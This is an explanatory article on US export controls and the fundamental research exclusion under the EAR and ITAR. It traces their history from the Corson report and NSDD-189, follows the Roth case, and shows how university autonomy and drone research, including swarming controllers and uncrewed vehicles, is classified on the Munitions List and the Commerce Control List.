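# Export Controls, the Fundamental Research Exclusion and the Open Publication of Autonomy and AI Research

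## How export control came to cover knowledge, and why research was exempted

Export controls are laws that require a government licence before certain goods, software or know-how can go abroad. In the United States they also cover knowledge that never crosses the border. Showing a controlled drawing to a foreign colleague in Tennessee can count as an export to that colleague's home country. Many robotics and AI groups at American universities include foreign students, so a strict version of this rule would stop much ordinary research. The government therefore exempts work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, under the fundamental research exclusion. The exemption came out of an argument in the early 1980s about how the Soviet Union was obtaining American technology.

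A prosecution from Knoxville, Tennessee, shows what the rule means inside a laboratory. In 2004 the Air Force hired a local company, Atmospheric Glow Technologies, to develop plasma actuators, devices that help steer a small military drone by disturbing the air over its wings with ionised gas. John Reece Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, consulted on the project and proposed two graduate students for it, one American and one Chinese. The company balked at the Chinese student. As a compromise, the American took the export-controlled data and the Chinese student worked at the university without it. Roth thought the separation unnecessary, and according to the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Roth* (2011), the appeals ruling in the case, the Chinese student eventually got access to the company's weekly reports. As far as the law was concerned, those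 reports had now gone to China. (Roth also took some project files there in person, on a lecture trip in May 2006, though nobody opened the electronic ones.)

A jury convicted Roth in September 2008 on fifteen counts of unlicensed export, plus conspiracy and wire fraud. He received 48 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. On appeal, Roth argued that the data was not yet military because the next tests would use a commercially available aircraft. The Sixth Circuit rejected this, reasoning that the controls applied at every stage because the project's final aim was to put the actuators on military drones. The court also held that prosecutors need only prove that a defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, not that the defendant knew the item was on a particular government list.

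### Two sets of rules

Two departments each keep one such list. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items, those with both civilian and military uses. The specific ones appear on the Commerce Control List. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the military items on the US Munitions List. Roth's case fell under the ITAR.

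Controlled know-how is called "technology" in the EAR and "technical data" in the ITAR. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical data*, the ITAR term covers information needed to design, develop, make, operate, repair or modify a defence article, including blueprints, photographs and instructions. It also covers software directly related to a defence article. The definition excludes general scientific and engineering principles commonly taught in universities, and anything in the public domain.

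The deemed export rule applied to Roth's student. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* (2016), releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is an export. That clause does not cover object code, the compiled form that computers run and people can hardly read. The ITAR treat the release of technical data to a foreign person the same way. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from the Stanford accelerator laboratory, lists reading specifications or plans, a conversation, and hands-on training as releases, so a release can occur without anyone handing over a copy.

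The country an export is deemed to go to depends on the recipient's nationality. The EAR use the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while the ITAR use every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. A conversation with an Iranian engineer who has since become Canadian is therefore an export to Canada under the EAR, but to both Canada and Iran under the ITAR. The deemed export rule does not apply to American permanent residents or naturalised citizens, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*. Under the EAR, a deemed export needs a licence only if sending the same information to that country would need one, so many conversations are legally exports but need no licence.

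### What autonomy research consists of

Autonomy research is the study of how a machine can carry out a task without a person steering it from moment to moment. The software that does this is usually built in layers, which engineers collectively call a control architecture. It helps to distinguish the layers because export rules tend to cover one but not the next.

Consider a small drone on its way to photograph a bridge. Its sensing layer takes in raw measurements from cameras, gyroscopes, accelerometers and a satellite receiver, and may pick out objects such as cables or trees in the images. All of these measurements are noisy and some of them disagree. The state estimation layer turns them into a single best guess of where the drone is, how fast it is moving and which way it is pointing. The textbook method, the Kalman filter, does so by predicting and then correcting:

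new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − expected measurement)

The more reliable the sensor is relative to the prediction, the larger the gain K. The planning layer uses the estimate, the destination and the known obstacles to work out a path; in newer systems a trained neural network may do part of this. Low-level control then compares the path with the estimated state, often hundreds of times a second, and adjusts the motors to reduce the difference. Below the software are the actuators, the hardware that produces physical force, which included Roth's plasma devices.

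Autonomy software shows little sign of its intended use. A state estimator that steadies a drone beside a bridge uses the same mathematics as one that steadies a missile, and the civilian version may well have appeared first, in a conference paper. Officials began to worry about such research well before small drones were common.

### From goods to know-how

American export control began with goods. The government introduced controls in July 1940 and expected to drop them after the war, but then passed the Export Control Act of 1949 to restrict trade with the Soviet bloc, as Wallerstein recounts in *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology*. That act and its successors produced the EAR. The ITAR followed in 1954.

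Export controls covered information from early on, because the Commerce Department read the 1949 act as giving it discretion over technical data as well as goods. According to the Congressional Research Service (1983), for a time scientists who mailed unclassified papers to colleagues abroad had to label the envelope "Export license not required".

Export control began to focus on know-how in 1976, when a Defense Department task force under J. Fred Bucy, the president of Texas Instruments, argued that for most technologies the government should be guarding design and manufacturing knowledge instead of products. It reasoned that a country that learned to design and manufacture a machine would gain an industry rather than a single machine. Congress adopted the idea in the Export Administration Act of 1979, which ordered a list of militarily critical technologies. The list ran to about 700 pages,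 and because some of them were classified, exporters could not always see what was on it.

Relations with Moscow collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and officials began applying these rules to scientific meetings. In February 1980 the government told the organisers of a conference on computer memory that they needed an export licence to admit scientists from the Communist bloc. That December the head of a Defense Department microchip programme suggested using the EAR and ITAR to regulate the release of unclassified research. Five university presidents protested that "the science underlying high technologies cannot be put back into the bottle".

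In December 1981 the State Department asked four universities to restrict a visit by N. V. Umnov, a Soviet robotics expert. Under its terms, Umnov could discuss robotics only at a theoretical level, could not enter industrial facilities, and could not see any research funded by the Defense Department, even if it was unclassified. Stanford replied that it could not receive Umnov on those terms, and Wallerstein reports that no compromise emerged. The largest clash came in August 1982 at an optical engineering symposium in San Diego, where the Defense Department objected to papers days before their presentation because Soviet scientists would attend. Researchers withdrew more than 150 of the 626 papers.

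The officials had reasons for alarm. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) described a Soviet national programme, dating back at least to the 1930s, to acquire Western technology for weapons. Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, compared the KGB's network to "a gigantic vacuum cleaner". Dual-use research was harder to control because much of it, including work on industrial robotics, was privately funded, and the government could not restrict that work through its own contracts. This evidence did not establish how much the Soviet Union was getting from universities.

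### The Corson report

The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study of that question. Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, chaired the panel. Its report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), is usually called the Corson report. The panel found that a substantial amount of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, much of it directly relevant to weapons, but that very little of it had come from universities and open scientific communication.

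The intelligence agencies gave the whole panel secret briefings, and six members saw more. The agencies could not identify any specific damage to national security from academic sources, and none of the well-documented losses involved open scientific communication. Intelligence officials estimated that about 70 percent of the militarily significant technology lost came through Soviet and East European intelligence services. In the *Statement of Admiral B.R. Inman* (1982) to a Senate subcommittee, Admiral Bobby Inman of the CIA attributed "only a small percentage" to direct exchanges between scientists and students. Publications and legal purchases were counted together in most of the remainder, so the figures give no separate share for journals.

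The panel acknowledged the limits of its evidence. To show that a piece of research had done harm, an analyst would have to trace it from an American laboratory to a Soviet agency, then into Soviet industry, and finally into a weapon that it had improved. There was plenty of evidence that the Soviets were trying to collect information, but very little about the final step. The agencies had begun their joint study of the problem only in late 1981. The National Academy of Sciences therefore called its negative finding "open to varying interpretations". The finding is best read as meaning that people with unusually good access failed to find damage after a short search. The intelligence community also believed that Soviet interest in universities was growing, and the panel thought it too early to judge.

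The report also treated papers and people differently. The intelligence agencies worried most about the know-how a visitor picks up by working in a laboratory for months, which rarely gets into print. The panel's evidence therefore made a stronger case for leaving publication unrestricted than for leaving every laboratory open, and the deemed export rule applies to what happens in the laboratory.

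On policy, the panel preferred "security by accomplishment" to security by secrecy: the country would stay safer by inventing faster than by hiding what it had. It recommended no restriction on any university research, basic or applied, unless the technology met four conditions together:

- It was developing rapidly, with a short path from basic science to application.
- It had identifiable direct military uses, or was dual-use and involved production techniques.
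- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

The fourth condition is demanding because it exempts anything already known in a country with looser controls. For the few projects that met all four conditions and still did not warrant classification, the panel would have allowed mild contract terms. An agency could keep nationals of designated countries off the project, and it could have 60 days to request changes to a manuscript, but the university could publish regardless. The panel did not want the EAR or ITAR used for these cases.

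### The directive of 1985

The White House first moved toward a middle category. Its December 1982 study order, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, borrowed the Academy's title and aimed to produce a policy for protecting "Sensitive, but Unclassified, Scientific Information". Almost three years later, President Reagan issued a policy that was close to the opposite.

National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) is the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, dated 21 September 1985. It defined fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". It distinguished this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design, production and product use, where people ordinarily withhold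 results for commercial or security reasons. The definition depends on whether such results are customarily published, not on how useful they might be to an army.

The products of such research were to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control over federally funded work at a university or laboratory, the government was to classify it. An agency had to decide whether to classify the work before awarding a grant, and to review its grants periodically afterwards. This made research much more predictable for universities. A university that declines secret work could turn down a classified project at the start, rather than learn ten days before a conference that a paper could not be presented.

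The last sentence of the directive forbade any other restriction on unclassified research of this kind, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which include the export control laws. Lewis Branscomb, then chief scientist at IBM, welcomed the directive in *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* (1985), but noted that an agency that wanted control could still use classification, the obvious method, or the export laws, a "more subtle" one. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called the phrase a loophole. It pointed out that the memorandum sent to cabinet officers with the directive stressed that agencies kept their statutory power over unclassified information, and did not mention using that power with caution.

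The critics had a point, because Corson's panel had wanted the EAR and ITAR kept away from borderline research, and the exception in Reagan's directive allowed them to apply. In another respect, the directive gave universities more than the panel had asked for, since it left agencies no room to create a grey area by policy alone. Branscomb left open whether the export regulations would follow the president's policy. The Commerce Department was trying to follow the directive's spirit as it redrafted its rule on research, but Branscomb called for continued vigilance and warned that rules meant to cover every circumstance often become rigid.

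The directive was a weak guarantee. It is a president's instruction to the executive agencies. Congress never voted on it, a later president can withdraw it, and its wording commits only "this Administration". It also cannot override a statute. The Arms Export Control Act, the law behind the ITAR, makes wilful unlicensed export a crime, and the Sixth Circuit noted in Roth's appeal that courts may not review whether an item belongs on the Munitions List.

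Later administrations kept the policy. In 2001 Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, wrote that it would remain in effect pending a review of export controls (*Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD-189*), and in 2010 the Defense Department reaffirmed it for the research it funds. But a researcher charged with an export violation needs a defence in the regulations themselves. The Commerce and State Departments have both written versions of the exemption into their regulations, with conditions that the directive does not contain.

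## The fundamental research exclusion, step by step

The exemption is now in three short provisions. Section 734.7 of the EAR covers published information, section 734.8 covers the results of fundamental research, and section 120.34 of the ITAR covers both under the name "public domain". The EAR and ITAR rules overlap a good deal, but a project can be exempt under one and not the other.

Suppose a university laboratory in Ohio builds a controller that flies small quadrotors (four-rotor drones) through a forest. A federal agency pays for most of the work, and a company pays for the rest and lends the laboratory a sensor with an export-controlled manual. The group plans to publish a paper, put its code in a public repository, and ship a prototype to a partner university in Brazil. A doctoral student from India works on the controller every day. The controller is an ordinary civilian one, so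 the EAR apply to it, but if it had certain technical features, it would be a military item under the ITAR.

### The rules in force

Under section 734.7, unclassified technology or software is "published", and so outside the EAR, once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further dissemination. The section's examples include open libraries, subscriptions that anyone can buy, conferences open to the interested public and public websites. Sending a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to co-authors, journal reviewers, conference organisers or other fundamental researchers also qualifies, as long as the sender intends it to become public if accepted. eCFR's *Published*, current to August 2026, lists two exceptions: certain encryption software, and files that a machine can use directly to make a gun.

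Section 734.8 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* protects results that are not yet public. It excludes from the regulations technology or software that arises during or results from fundamental research, if the researchers intend to publish it. Like President Reagan's 1985 directive, the section defines fundamental research by whether scientists ordinarily publish such results. Unlike the directive, it also requires that the researchers have not accepted restrictions on the work for proprietary or national security reasons. Most of the ways to lose the exclusion involve failing to meet that requirement.

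CustomsMobile's *Public domain*, a reprint of ITAR section 120.34 checked in February 2026, lists eight routes by which information becomes public domain. Six are ordinary kinds of publication: bookshops and newsstands, open subscriptions, second-class mail, public libraries, patents, and open conferences in the United States. The other two are public release in any form after the responsible government agency has approved it, and fundamental research at accredited American institutions of higher learning. The definition is older in style and omits websites, though the University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* counts those without access controls as public domain.

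| | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Test for research results | Scientists ordinarily publish such results, and these researchers intend to | Scientists ordinarily publish such results |
| Who may do the research | Anyone, including a company | Accredited institutions of higher learning |
| Where | Any country | The United States |
| Software | Named alongside technology | Not named |
| Results not yet published | Excluded if meant for publication | Disputed |
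| Manuscripts sent to reviewers | Count as published | Not listed |
| Open conferences | Any country | The United States only |

Five questions are enough to sort most of what a laboratory handles:

1. What is the laboratory sharing: its results, information it received from someone else, or a physical object?
2. Who pays, and on what terms?
3. Do the researchers intend to publish?
4. Has anyone accepted a restriction?
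5. Where does the work take place?

### What the laboratory is sharing

The exclusion covers what comes out of research. Under a note to section 734.8, it does not cover controlled technology or software released to researchers so that they can do the work. SLAC's *Fundamental Research* applies the same limit to ITAR information.

The sensor manual therefore stays controlled, even if the rest of the project is open. If the Indian student reads it, the laboratory has made a deemed export to India and may need a licence. The manual would no longer be subject to the EAR only if the sponsor published it, or gave it to the researchers intending it to become public.

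The rules treat using the sensor differently from reading its manual. Under the EAR, letting a foreign person inspect an object is a release only if the inspection reveals controlled technology or source code. The student can usually mount the sensor on a quadrotor and process its images without learning how to design or build such a sensor. The ITAR rule is similar. *International Traffic in Arms* (2016), a State Department rule that revised several definitions, confirms that simple attributes such as size and weight are not technical data.

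Every item in the United States is subject to the EAR unless a specific exclusion applies. The fundamental research exclusion covers only information and software, never physical objects, so the prototype bound for Brazil is an ordinary export. The laboratory has to check whether the drone or its parts appear on the Commerce Control List, and whether the entry requires a licence for Brazil. If they are not on the list, they fall into a residual class called "EAR99". EAR99 items are still subject to the EAR, but they need a licence only where another rule requires one, for example because of who will use them. The laboratory can email its Brazilian partner everything it plans to publish about building the drone without these checks.

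The ITAR also control "defence services", which include assisting or training a foreign person in work on a military item. This assistance can be controlled even when the information involved is in the public domain. Suppose the Brazilian partner asks the Ohio group to help fit its published controller to a military drone. Anyone can download the code, but the engineering help could still need State Department approval. The department reasoned in draft definitions in the Federal Register (2015) that developing a military item, or integrating something else into one, inherently advances another country's military capacity, whether or not the helper uses public information.

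Universities worried that this would interfere with teaching and scientific communication. The department replied that a university employee's normal duties mostly do not include such assistance. This is more reassuring for a lecturer who explains state estimation than for a consultant who debugs a foreign ministry's aircraft.

### Who pays, and whether the group intends to publish

Whether research qualifies for the exclusion depends on the terms attached to its funding, not on the source alone. Federally funded research can qualify under both sets of rules, and company-funded research can qualify under the EAR.

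The EAR have two tests of intention where the ITAR have one. The results must be of a kind that scientists ordinarily publish, and the researchers must intend to publish them. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication counts as fundamental whether or not a journal ever accepts it. The forest-flight paper is therefore outside the EAR while the group writes it, while reviewers in other countries read it, and after it is published. If every conference rejects it, the group can still post it online.

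The code repository gets the same treatment, because section 734.8 names software as well as technology. Before release, members of the group can share the code with the Brazilian laboratory as a research result that they intend to publish. Once it is on a public website, it is published. (If the repository includes encryption software, for example to protect the radio link, the group has to check the separate encryption rules.)

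The professor might later decide to keep the best version of the path planner for a start-up company and release a simpler one. Under another note to section 734.8, results become subject to the EAR once a researcher, institution or company decides to keep them restricted or proprietary. The commercial version then comes under the EAR while the simpler one stays outside, even though the same people wrote both in the same month. Sending the commercial version to Brazil or showing its source code to the Indian student is now an export. It may not need a licence, but the laboratory has to check.

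The ITAR wording depends less on anyone's plans. Section 120.34 covers research "where the resulting information is ordinarily published", which describes the scientific community's usual practice. The wording leaves unclear what happens when a group in an open field chooses to withhold a single result without having promised anyone it would. The separate distinction between fundamental and proprietary research suggests that the result would lose protection, as it does under the EAR.

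### Whether anyone has accepted a restriction

Sponsors often want to see a paper before publication, and some of their reviews are harmless. The EAR accept three kinds:

- A review solely to protect patent rights, if it delays publication only temporarily.
- A review by the sponsor solely to make sure that the paper does not accidentally disclose proprietary information that the sponsor supplied.
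- A federal agency's review of its own scientists' work, or the equivalent review at a federally funded research and development centre.

The company that lent the sensor can therefore ask to read the forest-flight paper and check that it does not reproduce the manual. It can also ask for a short delay to file a patent, although the regulation does not set a maximum length. But the review puts the exclusion at risk if the contract lets the company block the paper, or remove the laboratory's crash statistics because they make the sensor look bad. Those statistics are the laboratory's results, not information the company supplied.

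A laboratory can also voluntarily submit a paper for government review before publication. Under the EAR, the work keeps the exclusion as long as the researchers release it in line with the review and any resulting controls.

Government funding terms need closer reading. The EAR give three examples of specific national security controls: a review in which the government can withhold permission to publish, a limit on sharing unpublished results with people who are not US citizens, and a limit on their participation in the research. Many researchers look for publication clauses but forget about the limits on people. A grant that lets the Ohio group publish everything could still take its work out of the exclusion by barring the Indian student from the team. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* states that the lab's staff lose the exclusion if they accept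 citizenship-based limits on who may join a research team.

Neither a general reference to the export laws nor a reminder that the government may classify the work is a specific control under the EAR, so neither removes the exclusion. A contract that only tells the university to obey the EAR and ITAR also leaves the exclusion intact.

An informal promise to restrict publication can forfeit the exclusion just as a formal one can. The EAR definition depends on whether "the researchers" have accepted restrictions, and the ITAR version covers restrictions that the university "or its researchers" accept. Neither requires a signed contract. Suppose the university's lawyers remove an approval clause from the sponsorship agreement, and the professor then emails the sponsor, promising not to publish anything without its consent. The contract no longer restricts publication, but the professor has accepted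 a restriction. The university may not find out about the promise until someone asks why a paper is late.

Under the EAR, results qualify for the exclusion again once all the restrictions have expired or the parties have removed them, so the professor could repair the mistake by getting a written release from the promise. Until then, the results are subject to the EAR, and the laboratory has to work out whether the Indian student needs a licence to see them, which it would not have to do under the exclusion. Often the student will not need a licence, because much civilian technology does not require one for India.

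The ITAR text is shorter and stricter. University work does not count as fundamental research if the university or its researchers accept "other restrictions on publication", or if the US government funds it and specific access and dissemination controls apply. The text does not list reviews that are exempt from counting as restrictions. A 30-day patent delay might not be a "restriction", but section 120.34 does not settle this. The State Department's 2015 draft was stricter still. It required that researchers be free to publish "without any restriction or delay", and a sponsor's review for proprietary information counted against them. A university that works on anything close to the Munitions List therefore cannot assume that a review clause that is safe under the EAR is also safe under the ITAR.

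### Where the work takes place

The EAR outcome would be the same if the forest-flight project belonged to a drone company that wanted to publish, because section 734.8 does not require researchers to work at a university. *Resources for SRAs*, a University of South Florida guide for research administrators, notes that the ITAR, unlike the EAR, limit fundamental research to accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States. A company whose controller came under the ITAR therefore could not use the fundamental research exclusion, even if it published as freely as a university.

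The EAR and the ITAR also differ on where the research takes place. Suppose the Ohio group spends a month testing in a Brazilian forest. Its flight data and code can still be fundamental research under the EAR, because section 734.8 does not mention location. The quadrotors the group packs in its luggage are still exports. If the controller were a military item, the text of section 120.34 of the ITAR would not cover the results from Brazil, and the group would need to rely on something other than the fundamental research exclusion.

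In 2015, the State Department proposed relaxing part of this rule. Its draft would have covered research at accredited American institutions and any research that the US government funded in whole or in part, so some companies and independent institutes would have qualified. The department never adopted the change.

### A foreign student's daily work

The Indian student spends most days writing code, reading flight logs and discussing what went wrong. This information arises during fundamental research, and the group intends to publish the results, so none of it is subject to the EAR. Sharing it with the student is therefore not a deemed export and needs no licence. A separate exclusion for course teaching and associated laboratories covers what the student learns in the university's listed robotics course.

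Export controls can still apply to parts of the student's day, such as opening the sensor manual or working on the version of the planner that the professor has kept for the start-up. A sensible laboratory stores those files separately and tells everyone which folders are controlled. This safeguard is imperfect, and a similar separation broke down in Roth's project.

If the controller were a military item, the status of unpublished daily work would be much less clear. Section 120.34 begins by defining public domain as "information which is published and which is generally accessible or available to the public". It then lists fundamental research as one of the routes. This leaves two readings:

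- **Strict reading:** research results are public domain only once someone has published them. The South Florida guide warns that unpublished results may not qualify unless the responsible government agency has approved their unlimited release.
- **Broad reading:** results of fundamental research qualify from the start, because scientists ordinarily publish them. AUECO, an association of university export control officers, described the common interpretation as being that the ITAR do not cover research results.

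On the strict reading, every unpublished flight log could be technical data, and showing it to a foreign student would need a licence or an exemption. The ITAR have an exemption for disclosures to foreign persons who are genuine full-time regular employees of a university, but it does not cover a student without such a job. Sharing only compiled code would not avoid this requirement. A commenter on the State Department's draft definitions asked it to stop treating the release of object code to a foreign person as an export, but the department refused in 2016 because it considered the items left on the Munitions List too sensitive.

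The broad reading seems better supported. In *International Traffic in Arms* (2015), the preamble to its draft definitions, the State Department proposed to exclude research results that were "intended to be published". It described this as consistent with the existing provision, apart from the extension to government-funded research. If so, the existing provision already covered results that were not yet published. But the proposed rule was not adopted, and a laboratory that relied on its preamble would be putting a student's career at risk.

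### Whether publishing can free technical data

The ITAR definitions are also circular. Technical data excludes information in the public domain, and information enters the public domain when someone publishes it. If an engineer at a weapons company posts drawings of a missile fin on a public website, one reading is that the drawings are now public, so they are no longer technical data and the engineer did not need a licence. Another reading is that the drawings were technical data when the engineer posted them, so posting them exported them to every country at once.

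The wording gives the engineer some support. Section 120.34 mentions government approval in only one of its eight routes, the one for public release "in any form". If every route needed approval, there would be little reason to mention it there. The obvious objection is that this reading would make the rule useless, because anyone barred from emailing the drawings to one foreigner could legally give them to the whole world instead.

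This is less of a problem under the EAR, because section 734.7 has no general approval requirement. Except for the encryption software and gun files, a company that owns unclassified dual-use technology can take it out of the EAR by publishing it. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Publicly available, public domain, and open source* warns researchers that the two regimes differ on how information can become public.

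The State Department tried to settle the ITAR question in its June 2015 proposal. Under the draft, technical data released without authorisation would remain technical data instead of entering the public domain, whether or not the government had paid for it. Authorisation could come from the State Department's own export office, the Defense Department's Office of Security Review, the relevant contracting agency, or another official with the power to give it. Anyone who passed the data on knowing that the original release was unauthorised would also break the rules, and the government could give them that knowledge by sending a notice.

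The department maintained that the approval requirement was "not new" and only spelled out what the ITAR already required. The rule on passing information on was new, however, and it would have reached people with no connection to the original release. A robotics student who downloaded a file from a public website could have been free to share it only until a letter arrived.

The proposal would have had a limited effect on university research, because the same preamble stated that results of fundamental research were not technical data and needed no approval before release. If the forest-flight controller were a military item but the project met all the ITAR conditions, the group could publish its paper without approval. The approval requirement would have mattered more to company engineers, hobbyists, and university groups that had forfeited the exclusion, because none of them could use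 it.

The department did not adopt the approval clause. Its June 2016 rule revised the definitions of "export" and related terms, and left the remaining 2015 definitions to "separate rulemakings". The department also dropped, for the time being, a draft clause that would have expressly made posting technical data on a public network an export, but said that existing controls remained in place. That September, a follow-up by the State Department (2016) made further changes, including to the definition of "retransfer", which means a change of user or use within one foreign country. In March 2022 the department reorganised its definitions and moved public domain from section 120.11 to section 120.34. The list of routes in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) matches the present one.

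The circularity therefore remains. The ITAR text still lacks the proposed approval clause, but the department did not concede that approval is unnecessary when it shelved the clause, because it had described the clause as a restatement of existing law. For technical data outside the fundamental research exclusion, asking for approval before publishing is much safer. An engineer who had read the department's 2015 explanation would also struggle to claim, under the test in Roth's appeal, that they did not know the conduct was unlawful.

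The question may come up again. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) counted ten planned changes to the ITAR and the Munitions List on the State Department's agenda in September 2025. A later department document, listed in PolicyRisk's *State Dept Seeks Input on Secret Defense Export Paperwork*, concerns a review of the Munitions List "and Related Definitions and License Exemptions". That title is broad enough to include the definition of public domain.

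The EAR provisions look more settled. As of April 2026, section 734.8 still had its June 2016 wording. In November 2026 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security amended the part of the EAR that contains this section through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), but the changes it summarised there concern advanced chips and overseas data centres, not publication or fundamental research.

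## When an autonomous system's software becomes a military item

The fundamental research exclusion leaves several of the Ohio laboratory's items under export control: the prototype bound for Brazil, the planner that the professor has kept for the start-up, and any results on which someone has accepted a restriction. The laboratory has to work out which government list covers each item, since that determines which department issues licences and which destinations require one. This process, called classification, is easy for most civilian robots but hard for groups of drones, because the Munitions List defines a military swarm partly by capabilities that civilian researchers study.

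### The order of review

An exporter first checks the Munitions List. Under eCFR's *General Policies and Processes*, current to August 2026, an article is on the list if an entry names or describes it, or if it falls under a catch-all paragraph for things "specially designed" for a listed item. If both apply, the specific entry takes priority.

If no Munitions List entry covers an item, the exporter checks the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code such as 9A012. The first digit gives the subject (7 is navigation and avionics, 9 is aerospace and propulsion) and the letter gives the kind of item (A for equipment, D for software, E for technology). The "600 series" entries cover less sensitive military items, so exporters check them before the ordinary dual-use entries. An item that is subject to the EAR but on neither list is classified as EAR99.

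Classification starts with the Munitions List because its controls are stricter and still apply when an item is built into another product. A listed flight controller stays under the ITAR after someone installs it in a crop-spraying drone, unless the regulations specifically provide otherwise.

### "Specially designed" and the commodity jurisdiction request

eCFR's *§ 120.41 Specially designed* sets out the ITAR definition. An item qualifies if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function that a Munitions List entry describes. A part or piece of software also qualifies if it is simply for use in or with a defence article. That would cover every screw in a fighter jet, so the definition has five exclusions for parts and software:

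- The government has already ruled that the item comes under the EAR.
- It is a fastener or another basic part, such as a washer or a spring.
- It is equivalent to something used in an unlisted product that is or was in production.
- Its developers knew that it would be for both listed and unlisted products.
- Its developers made it for general use, with no particular product or type of product in mind.

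Developers of autonomy software will most often rely on the last two exclusions. To use either, they must have documents from the time of development, such as design notes, marketing plans or contracts. A laboratory that never wrote down what its path planner was for cannot correct the omission later. Its staff also cannot claim the general-use exclusion by deliberately not asking what a sponsor wants the planner for, because the definition of knowledge includes wilful avoidance of the facts.

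An exporter who is still unsure can ask the State Department to decide whether an item is on the Munitions List by filing a commodity jurisdiction request. The department consults the Defense and Commerce Departments and considers the item's form, function, performance and history. It gives a preliminary response within ten working days, and the applicant can ask for faster handling if there is no final answer after 45 days. Appeals go to more senior officials in the same department rather than to the courts.

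Software that matches no entry on the US Munitions List can still be controlled as a military item. Category XXI lets the State Department add an unlisted article that gives a critical military or intelligence advantage, until it can amend the proper category.

### Autonomy on the Munitions List

Category VIII covers military aircraft, with or without a pilot. According to the July 2026 text in eCFR, it includes drones that are armed, drones specially designed to deliver munitions, and drones specially designed to incorporate another defence article. It also lists several kinds of control system:

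- Flight control and vehicle management systems with swarming capability.
- Threat-adaptive systems, which change an aircraft's path without the pilot's input to reduce the risk from hostile threats.
- Systems that adapt to damage or failure, if specially designed for a listed aircraft.
- Mission computers and vehicle management computers, if specially designed for a listed aircraft.

The swarming and threat-adaptive entries do not use the words "specially designed". They apply on the basis of capability alone, so a developer cannot use the exclusions above even with full documentation of a civilian purpose. If a swarming controller is a defence article, a drone specially designed to carry it is also on the Munitions List, even if the drone is unarmed.

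Other categories treat autonomy differently. The State Department (2025) confirmed that a ground vehicle's type of control or locomotion is irrelevant, even for machines called robots. A ground robot is on the list because of features such as armour, weapons or military mission equipment. For boats, autonomy alone may be enough. Category VI lists control systems for uncrewed vessels that can perceive and avoid fixed and moving hazards, and obey the rules of the road, without human intervention. An autonomous cargo ship would need such a system. Its owner could argue from the category's title, "Surface Vessels of War and Special Naval Equipment", that the entry covers only military vessels, but the entry has no exception for civilian ships.

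Underwater research raises a similar problem. Category XI covers autonomous systems for cooperative "sensing and engagement" by underwater vehicles. Oceanographers' vehicles may sense cooperatively, but they do not engage targets. But the category also lists acoustic modems that adapt to water conditions in real time, which a civilian team might well want.

From 15 September 2025, a revised entry covered uncrewed, untethered underwater vessels rated above 3,000 pounds and designed to operate without human interaction for more than 24 hours or 70 nautical miles, according to a State Department fact sheet. K&L Gates' *ITAR Final Rule Revises the USML and Adds New License Exemption* (2025) noted that this extended controls to large vehicles used in oceanography and the oil and gas industry. Kongsberg Discovery, a Norwegian manufacturer, called the thresholds "overly restrictive", but the department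 kept them and created a licence exemption for certain activities, as Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. The department later issued an interim rule that narrowed the controls on certain uncrewed underwater vehicles from 19 October 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

Sensors and navigation units are in Category XII, which often uses numerical thresholds. For example, it covers navigation systems whose position error grows by less than 0.28 nautical miles an hour without outside aids such as satellite signals. The cheap inertial sensors in a small quadrotor drift far faster than that. Category XII covers lidar, which measures distance with laser light, only if it is specially designed for a military end user.

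### Commerce's entries for drones and flight control

Most civilian drones that are not EAR99 come under 9A012, which covers certain uncrewed aircraft designed for controlled flight out of the operator's direct natural sight. The Commerce Department relaxed these controls twice in 2026. In January, an interim rule made it easier to export several kinds of civilian drone, including some that fly for 30 to 60 minutes, to allies and partners (Arnold & Porter, *BIS Streamlines Licensing Requirements for Certain Civil UAV Exports*, 2026). The department reasoned that consumers could now buy capabilities that had once given armies an advantage (quoted in ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Drone Export Controls to Bolster Defense Industrial Base*).

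The August rule went further. According to the law firm Steptoe, it raised the endurance threshold for national security controls from 30 minutes to three hours and dropped a test of how well a drone copes with gusts of wind. Each entry on the Commerce list gives reasons for control, which determine the countries that need a licence. For 9A012 they now work roughly as follows:

| Civilian drone | Reasons for control |
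|---|---|
| Flies under three hours and under 300 km | Anti-terrorism only; most destinations need no licence |
| Flies three hours or more | National security and anti-terrorism |
| Has a range of 300 km or more | Missile technology, in addition to the others |
| Carries certain thermal cameras, lasers or precise inertial sensors | National security and anti-terrorism, even on a short-range drone |

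Software and technology for these drones have their own entries (9D001, 9D002, 9D004 and 9E001), and the August rule removed the national security controls on them for drones in the lightest class. The change affects people as well as shipments, so the Indian student could probably now work on the start-up's version of the planner without a licence, though an Iranian student might still need one. Separate restrictions on military users and uses remain.

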